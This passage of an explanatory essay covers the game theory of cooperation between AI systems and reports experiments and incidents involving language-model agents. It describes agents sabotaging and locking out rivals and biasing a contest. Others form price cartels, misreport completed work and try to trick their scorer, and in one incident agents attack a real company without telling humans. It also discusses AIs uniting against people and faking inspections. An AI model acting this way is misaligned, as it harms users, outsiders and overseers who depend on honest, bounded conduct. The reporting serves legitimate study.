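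1. Let P be the statement that FairBot disbands when it faces its copy.
2. If a proof of P exists, FairBot finds it and disbands, so P is true.
3. The formal system can establish step 2 from FairBot's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
5. Each copy finds the proof, and both disband.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the argument still works if the program considers only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough, and Duclaux and colleagues have now checked this by computer. They also worked out what happens when this program meets a more trusting one, which disbands unless it finds a proof that the other will keep its troops. The trusting program disbands and gets 0, while the cautious one keeps its troops and gets 3.

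Other programs run their opponent instead of proving things about it. Advocates consider this sturdier and less "mind-bending", according to *Math for AI safety* (2026). In a version by Oesterheld, the program disbands with a small probability ε without running the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its choice. If the other program works the same way, it may start a simulation of its own. The chain ends when one program disbands without running another, and then every program above it disbands too. If ε is 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average.

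A program that always kept its troops would get 3 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.1, compared with 2 for cooperating. Cooper and colleagues explain that such programs in effect play a repeated game inside the simulation. The chance of another simulation, 1 − ε, acts as the discount factor. It has to be at least 1/2 for cooperation to hold, the same threshold as for generals who meet every year.

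This is harder with three players. If every program simulates two others, the simulations can multiply without end. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, avoids that, but a simulation in which player 2 cheats doesn't show whether player 2 started it or was punishing player 3. Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. They prove that without this shared list, simulation cannot support everything Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

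### Whether the code on display is the code that runs

These results assume that each player runs the program it shows. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always substitute a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player, only the stable outcomes of the original game remain possible, so both generals would keep their troops.

An imperfect check can be enough when the stakes are modest. If B detects a substitution before acting, A gets 1, and if B misses it, A gets 3. A gains nothing on average by cheating as long as B catches at least half of all substitutions. But if a successful betrayal were worth 20 to A because it removed B for good, B would have to catch about 95% of them. Readable code therefore helps least in situations like the two gunslingers', where people also find it hardest to make a believable promise.

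An AI system could hand over a copy of itself for inspection. The other side would still need evidence that the copy was genuine and that no different version was running elsewhere. Both systems could run on hardware that a neutral party controls, but then they would already have the trusted authority that groups of powerful agents usually lack.

Today's systems are also hard to interpret. They are neural networks made of billions of numbers set by training, and Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large one will do. Two systems that exchanged their files might learn about as much about each other's future behavior as two people who exchanged brain scans. One system could instead simulate the other, which doesn't require understanding its network. But as Duclaux and colleagues observe, watching a program in test cases reveals little about how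 it will behave in cases it can tell apart from the tests. In the theory, a simulated program cannot tell that it is in a simulation, but a system negotiating over real resources might have plenty of clues that it is not in one.

More capable systems may learn to read one another's networks, but they may also learn to fake what their own networks show, and it is hard to say which skill will improve faster. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways in which AI systems might bind themselves and finds none that clearly has all the properties it considers important. One such property is that the method allows many kinds of promises, not just the few that circumstances make easy.

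However, agents may not need to see everything. In computer simulations of the prisoner's dilemma by Duclaux and colleagues, programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other.

### Building a joint successor

AI systems might avoid the need for promises by merging. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AI systems to two companies that want to cooperate. Trading requires the companies to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with hidden information. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company has to monitor managers who pursue their own aims. Two AI systems could build a third, designed to pursue a weighted average of their goals, and transfer everything they own to it. Dai thought it would be much easier to check a new system during its construction than to verify what code an existing one is running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily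 merge into one.

Merging would solve the commitment problem that shifting power creates. In the earlier two-day example, the two prizes are worth 2 in total, and a war today is worth 1.3 to the declining side and 0.5 to the rising side. If both sides hand everything to a successor that reserves a fixed share for each side's aims, any share between 65% and 75% for the declining side is better for both than war. The rising side can't demand more tomorrow because it will no longer have any separate strength.

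The handover is risky because each side might keep something back or tamper with the successor's design. Each side could transfer its resources in small steps and stop if the other stops. Once the successor is stronger than what either side has left, it can enforce the rest of the deal.

Agreeing on the weights may be harder. The two sides in the example would still have to choose between 65% and 75%, and the choice would last forever. In Fearon's analysis, a longer future gives each side more reason to hold out for good terms, so a permanent merger could be the hardest deal to reach.

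A successor that maximizes a weighted average of two goals can also neglect one of them entirely. If each additional unit of resources is worth as much to each side as the last, a successor that gives A's goal a weight of 0.7 and B's a weight of 0.3 does best by spending everything on A's goal. To avoid this, the two sides would have to specify shares of resources instead, or have goals with diminishing returns. Trained networks also don't have a written list of goals to average. They could still negotiate a design for a successor, but they couldn't check it without specifying their goals precisely.

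Dai also saw a limit to verification by a trusted third party. Such verification might let minds that cannot merge rewrite themselves to share a goal, but there would be no third party once only two groups remained.

The two sides might also cooperate without fully merging. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026, rival systems make a treaty and a joint system called Consensus-1 enforces it. The scenario illustrates this option but is not evidence that such a treaty would work.

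### Copies of one model

Developers can run many identical copies of a model at once, and even the fragile copy-only program works between them. A copy may also reason that whatever leads it to disband will lead the other copy to disband too. It would then compare only the outcomes in which both do the same thing, and would prefer disbanding because each gets 2 if both disband and 1 if neither does.

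If copies of a model all want the same state of the world, they have nothing to bargain over and can fail to work together only through miscoordination. But identical copies can have opposed aims, as when a buyer and a seller each tell a copy of the same model to get the best price. Copies also start to have different experiences as soon as they begin work. Similar training is a weaker reason to expect unity than being copies, since people are built alike and often raised alike and still fight.

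Copies of a model could still reduce the number of parties to a bargain. If a few models do most of the world's work and the copies of each share an aim, an agreement among millions of systems might need only a few parties.

### Proving hidden strength

Readable systems could also reduce the danger from private information. In the earlier example, A does not know whether B is weak or tough, so it gambles on demanding 90 and gets 78 on average. Suppose B could open its records and prove which it is. A would demand 90 from a weak B and 70 from a tough one. Both would accept, so there would be no fight, and A would average 84. Neither type of B would be worse off. If a tough B always proved its toughness, A could infer that any B that kept its records closed was weak.

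Disclosure is sometimes dangerous. In 1904, for example, Japan could not tell Russia how it planned to attack without ruining the plan. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, studies agents that can make disclosure conditional on what the other side has committed to do. In principle, Japan could have shown its plan to a Russian program that was able to use it only to improve Russia's offer.

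Two AI systems that can learn each other's plans by reading code may still disagree about who would win a war, because the outcome also depends on facts that neither side knows. Stefan Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Center on Long-Term Risk) points out that agents with the same information can start from different assumptions, which in trained systems could come from accidents of training. In that case, showing each other their calculations would not prove either side wrong.

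### Incompatible ideas of a fair deal

Torges's main argument is that intelligence does not guarantee agreement. In his view, even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been sure of avoiding the Cuban missile crisis. Several deals may look fair, and two agents may insist on different ones.

Suppose A and B have 100 units of some resource to divide. A can use all of it, while B has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which here gives each side 50 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, here two thirds, so A gets about 67 units and B about 33. If A insists on 67 and B insists on 50, their demands add up to 117 units and they can't reach a deal, even though neither is lying and each might keep any deal it made.

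An agent may have good reason to refuse an offer it considers unfair, even if refusal means war, because an agent that accepts anything is easy to exploit. It might learn to refuse such offers in training or by imitating people. Torges expects clashes to be more likely between systems that different developers trained separately, and compares these systems to people from different cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Average offers from Western university students were usually 42% to 48% of the sum, while average offers in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%.

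Trying to agree on a principle of fairness first would only give the agents another bargain of the same kind, because each principle favours one of them. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". He accepts that many agents may be reasonable enough to settle on a principle by discussing it, but sees no guarantee that developers will end up with such agents.

Flexibility about principles helps agents coordinate in simple cases. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) describes agents that each hold a set of acceptable principles. When such an agent finds that its partner is following a different principle rather than cheating, it chooses again from its set instead of punishing the partner. Two agents whose sets overlap can reach nearly the best results available. But an agent that accepts only its favourite principle will get its way against a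 flexible partner, so each agent has some reason to be inflexible.

### Racing to commit

An agent that can make binding promises can also bind itself to a threat or a demand. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both do so at once, they crash. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences may rush to commit before they have thought carefully. In his example, one AI rewrites itself to punish anyone who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution, another does the same for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and the two go to war when they meet years later.

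A Center on Long-Term Risk research agenda from April 2026 describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, with a delay before either can see what the other has done. Suppose they would otherwise split 100 units equally, a lone demand for 60 succeeds and leaves the other side 40, and two such demands lead to a war that leaves each with 30. An AI then gains 10 by binding its successor if the other does not, but loses 10 if the other does. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each binds its successor half the time, so they fight in a quarter of cases and average 45 units each, compared with 50 if neither could bind a successor.

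With three or more agents, they could also race to find partners. Binding promises would let any two members of the group with powers of 3, 4 and 5 safely remove the third, so while one member deliberated, the other two might commit to removing it.

Kokotajlo argues that even agents smart enough to foresee this danger would be tempted to commit before a rival did, and so before they understood the situation well. Others argue that a rational agent would refuse to reward a rival for committing first, which would remove the reason to race. This refusal would deter a rival that expects it, but a rival that has already bound itself cannot back down. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that superintelligent systems could avoid such races. Within days, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw and claimed only that the method would keep a small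 overlap between demands from escalating.

The 2026 agenda proposes a partial remedy called a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever demands they were going to make. For example, they could agree that if talks fail, they will simulate a war and honour the result. In the example of A and B, this would save the 20 units that a war with a tough B would destroy. But a weak B accepts 10 only because it would lose 30 in a real war. A simulated war without those losses would be worth 40 to it, so both sides have to bargain as if the war would be real. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks AIs would probably use such schemes by default, but worries that a hasty earlier commitment could rule them out.

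### Whether rival AIs would side against people

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes two opposing views of what this would mean for people. In one, from the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, a variety of AIs would check one another as the branches of the American government do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky instead fears that AIs of equal power would cooperate closely enough to act as one. Both views could be partly right, since AIs might restrain each other and still hold unchecked power over people.

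A common-sense argument also suggests that rival AIs would unite, and it does not depend on readable code or merged goals. Powerful rivals usually deal with each other more often, and in more detail, than either deals with the weak. Suppose people offer one AI a reward for helping them against another. Before people meet with that AI again, the two AIs might exchange thousands of proposals. Even if neither AI felt any loyalty to the other, the rival could make a better offer than people could, because it knows better what the first AI wants.

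Supporters of this case point to European powers that hated each other and still divided up other people's land. Critics reply that colonisers mostly competed and fought with one another, and that some Native American nations fared much better than others partly because of which side they chose. Supporters question how many of those nations ended up better off as a result. The history of Siam and the Haudenosaunee suggests that rivalry helps the weak as long as both rivals need something from them. AIs might at first need people to run power stations and chip factories, but that need would shrink as machines took over the work.

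AIs that talk faster can explore more possible deals, but repeating a boast more often would not make it more believable. The common-sense case is therefore strongest when rivals can see what each receives, as Russia, Prussia and Austria could when they partitioned Poland.

If AIs could make binding promises to one another, people might lose an important protection. Suppose people have a power of 3 and two AIs have 4 and 5. Without such promises, the weaker AI needs people to protect it from the stronger one, so all three stay in the coalition and people keep a quarter of the spoils. If the AIs can commit to dividing the spoils between themselves, they can safely exclude people, and the weaker AI's share rises from 33% to 44%. People could compete for a partner only if their promises were equally believable, but they have no source code to show as evidence, as an AI might.

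Recent writing remains divided. *The polarity problem* argues that several rival superintelligences would probably be safer for people than one. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) treats a few AIs competing in a "semi-stable equilibrium" as a real possibility. It also notes that people who expect their present wealth to keep its value are assuming that many AIs will trade peacefully under human law.

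The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live comfortably off their property if AIs used the same laws among themselves as with people. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai doubted this because AIs that can merge would not need laws to keep the peace with each other. He added that an AI that lets people shut it down or alter it might be unable to merge with one that does not. Systems kept under human control could then be at a disadvantage against systems that are free to merge.

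## Experiments with AI agents

Today's AI systems cannot reliably prove what they will do, but people already use them as agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions such as writing code, sending messages or setting prices. Researchers can put these agents into the same kinds of games as human volunteers and run each game many times. The agents in the recent experiments are language models trained on huge amounts of human writing, which probably included a good deal about the prisoner's dilemma.

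### Promises that somebody enforces

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where purely self-interested players end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. Two were the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the two generals' game, and a three-player public goods game. In the trust game, one player chooses whether to invest and the other chooses whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price between $2 and $5, and the one who names the lower price gets a bonus at the other's expense.

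The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. In a single round, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time but contributed in only about a fifth of the public goods games.

The researchers then changed the rules in four ways. Repetition kept the same players together, with an 80% chance of another round. Reputation gave each player a new partner every round and a record of how that partner had behaved. The other two changes let players bind themselves.

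A mediator is a program that makes the decision for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read. In the generals' game, it could disband both armies if both generals delegate. If only one delegates, it could leave that general's army intact. Each general then does at least as well by delegating as by keeping their troops, whatever the other does.

A contract can change the payoffs so that each general does better by disbanding, whatever the other does. Suppose any general who keeps their troops must pay the other 2 points. If the other general disbands, keeping troops now brings 3 − 2 = 1 point, while disbanding brings 2. If the other general keeps their troops, disbanding brings 0 + 2 = 2 points, while keeping troops still brings 1 because the two payments cancel out.

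The table shows average scores across the four games, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates.

| Added rule | Average score | Score once better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
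| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a calculation in which all six models start equally common, and those that score above average gradually replace the others. With no added rule, this process eliminates GPT-4o, the most cooperative model. With repetition, a mediator or contracts, it mostly removes models that play badly, and the rest cooperate nearly all the time.

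The mediators and contracts worked because the experimenters enforced them. Their software carried out the mediator's plan and transferred the points, and no model could back out afterwards. The players therefore faced only the first of Fearon's two problems, reaching a deal, and not the second, enforcing it.

The models were fairly good at reaching deals. Each model proposed a mediator or a contract, and the players then voted on the proposals. In most of the games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70% to 90% of the time. Contracts in the trust game were an exception, perhaps because it is the only one of the four games where the players have different roles, which makes a fair deal less obvious.

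A group with no authority above it has to rely on something like repeated play, which raised the average only to 0.59. In theory, an 80% chance of another round is more than enough to support full cooperation in all four games, so the shortfall comes from how the models play. They also seem to respond differently from people to the chance of future rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising that chance from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference when partners stayed the same. When partners changed, the models cooperated more if another round was less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts.

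The models also made poor use of reputation. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. This weakness might matter more in a large population of agents than in a small, fixed group, because a few defectors can make everyone suspicious in a group whose membership changes.

These games last five rounds on average, and no player can eliminate another. They therefore provide little evidence about rivals who, like the two gunslingers, could win permanently with a single move.

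### If the enforcer cheats

An enforcer helps the players only if it is honest. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested this in a simulated town where agents could talk, work and vote, but also steal, attack each other and set fire to buildings. It used only Grok models because Grok agents had been the most violent in an earlier simulation, Emergence World, where all ten agents in the Grok town died within four days.

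In some runs, software checked every action and refused the forbidden ones. It blocked all 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs. In other runs, agents could commit crimes, but victims could report the offenders and have them punished. Punishment had no visible effect on the agents who received it. In one study, the median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

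One agent, whose instructions encouraged crime, committed at least 86% of the crimes in that study, so the result may not generalise to other agents. In four of five matched pairs of runs, agents committed fewer crimes when victims could prove their reports from a shared record, which suggests that the risk of getting caught may have deterred some of the other agents. Still, the study is a warning for theories of repeated games, because an agent that follows its instructions whatever happens to it has no reason to care about future losses.

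The researchers then divided the agents among three organisations and had one of the organisations run the town. When it was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against innocent agents. The victims kept filing complaints, and none proposed expelling the cheating organisation's agents, although the rules allowed it.

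In another version, every organisation held a copy of a shared record and checked each action for itself. The same attempts at cheating failed in all ten runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped design the system that keeps this record, and the agents had no way to attack it. The checks also work only for actions that pass through the software and break a clear rule, so they could block a theft but not detect an insincere promise or boast.

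### Copies with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language. The agents did not know about each other at first. Each group had four hours, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own, and sometimes hid what they were doing. Runs ended when one agent locked the others out of the system, when all but one gave up, when all three agreed on a truce, or when time ran out while they were still fighting.

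Groups of Mythos 5, the most capable model in the test, reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most groups of the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either settled the matter by force or never settled it.

The conflict began because each agent mistook the others' ordinary work for hostility. A message could clear up that mistake, but the three agents would still want different things, since the program could end up in only one language. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. Some Mythos 5 groups instead held a contest to see which language ran fastest.

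Like the lottery that could settle a dispute over a crown, a contest like this works only if the losers accept the result. It also gave the agents something new to bargain over. In one run, the agent responsible for the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. That agent won, and the other two accepted the result without anyone forcing them to.

In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked out its rivals and later restored their access as part of a truce. In Fearon's and Powell's models, a side that has won outright has no reason to give anything back. These agents may have restored access because they had little stake in the choice of language, or because they had learned in training not to harm other people's work. The test is therefore better evidence of how agents handle conflicting orders than of what they would do if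 each badly wanted to win.

The truces were not exactly what the users had asked for either. The losers of the contest abandoned their instructions because of an agreement they had made among themselves. That was sensible here, since nobody could have satisfied all three users, but putting an agreement between agents ahead of a user's orders could be harmful in a different case.

### Working towards the same goal

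Agents can also fail to coordinate when their goals don't conflict. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two agents each had to add a feature to the same program. They worked on separate copies and could message each other, and the researchers then combined their changes. The features were compatible but usually required edits to the same parts of the code.

The researchers created 652 of these tasks and tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, MiniMax-M2 and two Qwen models. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent assigned both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell as agents were added, from 69% with two to 47% with three and 30% with four.

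The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced clashes between their edits but did not make the agents more likely to succeed. For example, two agents might agree on who would change which lines but never discuss what values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, an agent acted as if its partner were not doing what the partner had clearly said it was doing. In 32%, an agent failed to keep a promise, and in 26% the two did not communicate properly. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the finished code.

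Unlike Octavian, the agents gained nothing by breaking their promises, so the threat of punishment would not have helped. They needed a way to check each other's work, such as pasting the finished code into a message. Pairs occasionally made agreements precise enough to check, and these often succeeded.

Anthropic tested larger teams by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. With 80 agents, teams of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but only a small fraction made it into the game. Changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Teams of the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but they did this by barely working together, with each agent mostly staying in its own files.

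Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most changes accepted. Telling the agents which teams to form, or putting one in charge, made little difference, and all the games were bad. Avoiding each other is a reasonable way to prevent conflict when a job divides into separate parts, as when the Roman commanders divided the provinces. Avoidance works less well when the parts have to fit together.

Another experiment shows that how well agents work together depends on the job. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, a job in which one agent's missing a flaw did not spoil the others' work. The agents built their own tools and began to specialise. A group of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computing effort. However, the separate agents had a smaller area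 to search, and within that area the two methods were about equally efficient.

### Whether more capable models coordinate better

Anthropic concludes that coordination does not naturally follow from greater intelligence, or from making each agent well behaved on its own. Some of its results support this. Sonnet 5 shared code better than Mythos Preview, although it belongs to a less capable line of models. Mythos agents also often locked out their rivals quickly before making peace, so their greater skill at first made them better at fighting.

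The truces in 98% of Mythos 5 runs are harder to reconcile with that conclusion, and so are the results of a test in which four agents discussed a choice such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so even the best groups lost some accuracy by having to share their facts through discussion.

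These results show that a gain in ability does not always bring a matching gain in coordination. They are still compatible with the claim that sufficiently capable models can learn to stop pointless fights and share what they know. Anthropic tested only its own models, and each new one differs from the last in both training and capability. The experiments therefore do not show whether Mythos 5 made peace because it understood the situation better or because its training had made it more inclined to.

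In *CoopEval*, the newer models cooperated less than GPT-4o in a single round but did better under a mediator or a contract. This may be because they are better at working out which choices benefit them. If so, more capable agents will cooperate more when the rules reward it and less when they do not, and whoever sets the rules will have a large influence on whether they cooperate.

### When every agent makes the same choice

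Anthropic found that copies of a model can fail to cooperate because they are alike. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their scores. Similarity might still help copies cooperate, since each can predict that the others will choose as it does, but it does not ensure that they will choose to cooperate.

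In a less strategic case, 18 of 30 agents working on a shared project gave their branches of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. Without a way to coordinate, each tried to get ahead by submitting requests rapidly. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied a slower failure of this kind. Four copies of a model each managed one electricity user, which had spare power by day and a shortage at night. All four could draw on a shared energy reserve, which refilled fastest when half full. Each agent aimed to keep its own supply going. The agents knew that heavy use could reduce future supplies for everyone, but they could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

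The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 in 180 runs of 24 rounds each. All three models preserved the reserve almost perfectly when it could replace at least as much energy as the four users needed from it, but overused it when it could not.

In the scarcest condition, the agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve each round, but the reserve could replace at most 9.17. They could have roughly closed the gap if each had cut its use by about half a kilowatt-hour, out of a nightly demand of 10. Instead, their early requests averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace. By the fifth to seventh round, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest, and the agents then had to rely more on costly grid power.

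Self-interest alone does not explain this apparent free riding. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what players who cared only about their own supply would do. Such players would preserve the reserve without an agreement if their discount factor were 0.95, but would overuse it somewhat more than the models did if it were 0.90. The models therefore behaved like impatient players, although nobody had told them to be impatient. Two of the three models are small and low-cost, and more capable ones might plan further ahead. In GovSim, a 2024 test with older models, most groups of agents also failed to preserve a renewable resource.

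It is unclear how far these results would apply to a mixed population, because many of the experiments used copies of one model with nearly identical instructions. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more because they will have different histories and come from different companies. But models from rival companies are trained on much of the same writing. They may therefore understand one another better than unrelated AI systems would, or share blind spots that cannot be found by testing only today's models.

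### Fixing prices

Agents have less trouble cooperating when they are supposed to compete. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, which each bought for 10, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they colluded. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

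Removing the private channel did not stop the agents from coordinating prices. They could still see each other's prices on a public board, and they matched them to the penny. No message proposed this, so investigators looking for an agreement would have found little evidence of one. However, the conditions were unusually favourable because the sellers had identical costs, unlike most real cartels, and so had little to disagree about.

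Vending-Bench Arena, a test by Andon Labs, makes such agreements harder to keep. Several models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and can email each other. In February 2026 Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel there, which raised bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models had.

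The improvement did not carry over to the next model. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only one to start price fixing. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. In one case it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

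Later that summer, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed under false names, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026) describes how one of their agreements failed. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. A cartel member that undercuts the others even slightly can win nearly all the sales until they respond.

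Opus 5 broke 11 truces over the whole test, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price fixing could violate American competition law, but later proposed setting price floors and dividing up the products.

These agents formed cartels readily but were bad at keeping them, whereas Anthropic's agents matched each other's prices even without talking. The two groups may have behaved differently because the vending machines belonged to models from rival companies, or because the models saw the test as a contest that only one could win. Too few runs have been published to tell. The betrayals did little for customers at first, since Sol's price cut saved them one cent a bottle.

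### Agents that can read each other's plans

Theorists proposed readable programs as a way to make promises believable, and researchers have begun to test whether agents can use them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first checked whether language models could understand such programs. The models read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers scrambled all the names in the code.

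That may be good enough for an even bet with small stakes, but not when a single betrayal could be ruinous. The programs also came from a public collection, and their writers were not trying to fool a reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi-K2 write its own programs. Each program received its opponent's code before a ten-round match, and after each match the agents could study the code and rewrite their own. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score honestly, some to deceive their opponent where that helped, and some simply to maximise their score.

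In the first match, the programs often inspected each other's code. Later they mostly responded to the opponent's past moves, using simple rules such as cooperating until the opponent defects. The agents still learned from each other's code between matches, but their cooperation seems to have depended more on ordinary retaliation than on the promises that readable code makes possible.

The honest agents did fairly well. The deceptive ones took some advantage of them but did not earn much more than their opponents overall. In a calculation where successful types became more common, an all-honest population and an all-deceptive one were each stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid and could take each other's, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. Readable programs therefore did not guarantee that cooperation would prevail.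 The experiments covered only pairs of players, so they did not test whether two agents would use readable code to gang up on a third.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) replaced the programs with strategies written in plain English. One player, the dictator, reads the other player's strategy and then either splits a sum equally with that player or takes all of it. Each strategy plays both roles against every strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 decided what each strategy would do, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it in more than 96% of cases.

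Of the nine strategies, the one that always took the money came last, and the one that always shared came second to last. The winner, called Mirror, shared only with strategies that would share with it. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, either sharing or taking would be consistent with its rule. Opus 4.6, the judge, chose sharing, so the result partly reflects its own tendency. The payoffs also made cooperation unusually attractive, because a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one.

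Glass then calculated which strategies would survive if successful ones spread, and found two stable outcomes when selection was strong. About 80% of random starting mixtures led to a group in which most members took from unconditional sharers, who almost disappeared. The other 20% led to a group that punished such exploitation, and unconditional sharers survived. In both groups, the members who remained common cooperated fully with each other.

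## What AI agents have done outside planned tests

In 2026, without anyone planning it, AI agents worked together in tests meant to measure how well each one did alone. These incidents are messier evidence than experiments, but they involve far more agents, and in one the agents harmed a real outsider.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on its own task. About 1,200 of them found one another, and around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into some of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report.

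The fullest account of how the agents treated each other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents were looking for a general way to trick the program that would score their work, and thought Hugging Face might hold clues about it. Of the 533 agents that had been in the group for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. Between three and six considered telling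 a human what was happening, but none did.

The agents were working together on an unusually easy kind of public good. A trick that fooled the scorer would have helped every agent that had an impossible task, and one agent could use it without taking anything from another. This made them more like Olson's allies on a frontier than like firms dividing a market. Because they had no prize to divide, they could mostly skip the bargaining over terms that breaks up so many cartels.

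The agents could still have left the work to others. METR did not notice any doing this, although a few stuck to their own tasks. Agents rarely traded favours explicitly. Most of the work also served the agents who did it. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group, according to an AI classifier that reviewed their reasoning.

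One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, 9 had received work that traced back to it. The coordinator had no obvious way to punish agents that ignored it. The group also developed rules about who owned a piece of shared work and when others could veto a risky step. When an agent asked whether it should email a stranger for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent dropped it.

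The rules sometimes failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. Another asked everyone to leave its work alone, later found that somebody had changed it, and suspected a reckless or malicious colleague. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, these clashes look more like miscoordination than conflict, because the agents broadly wanted the same result.

### Giving up a task for the group

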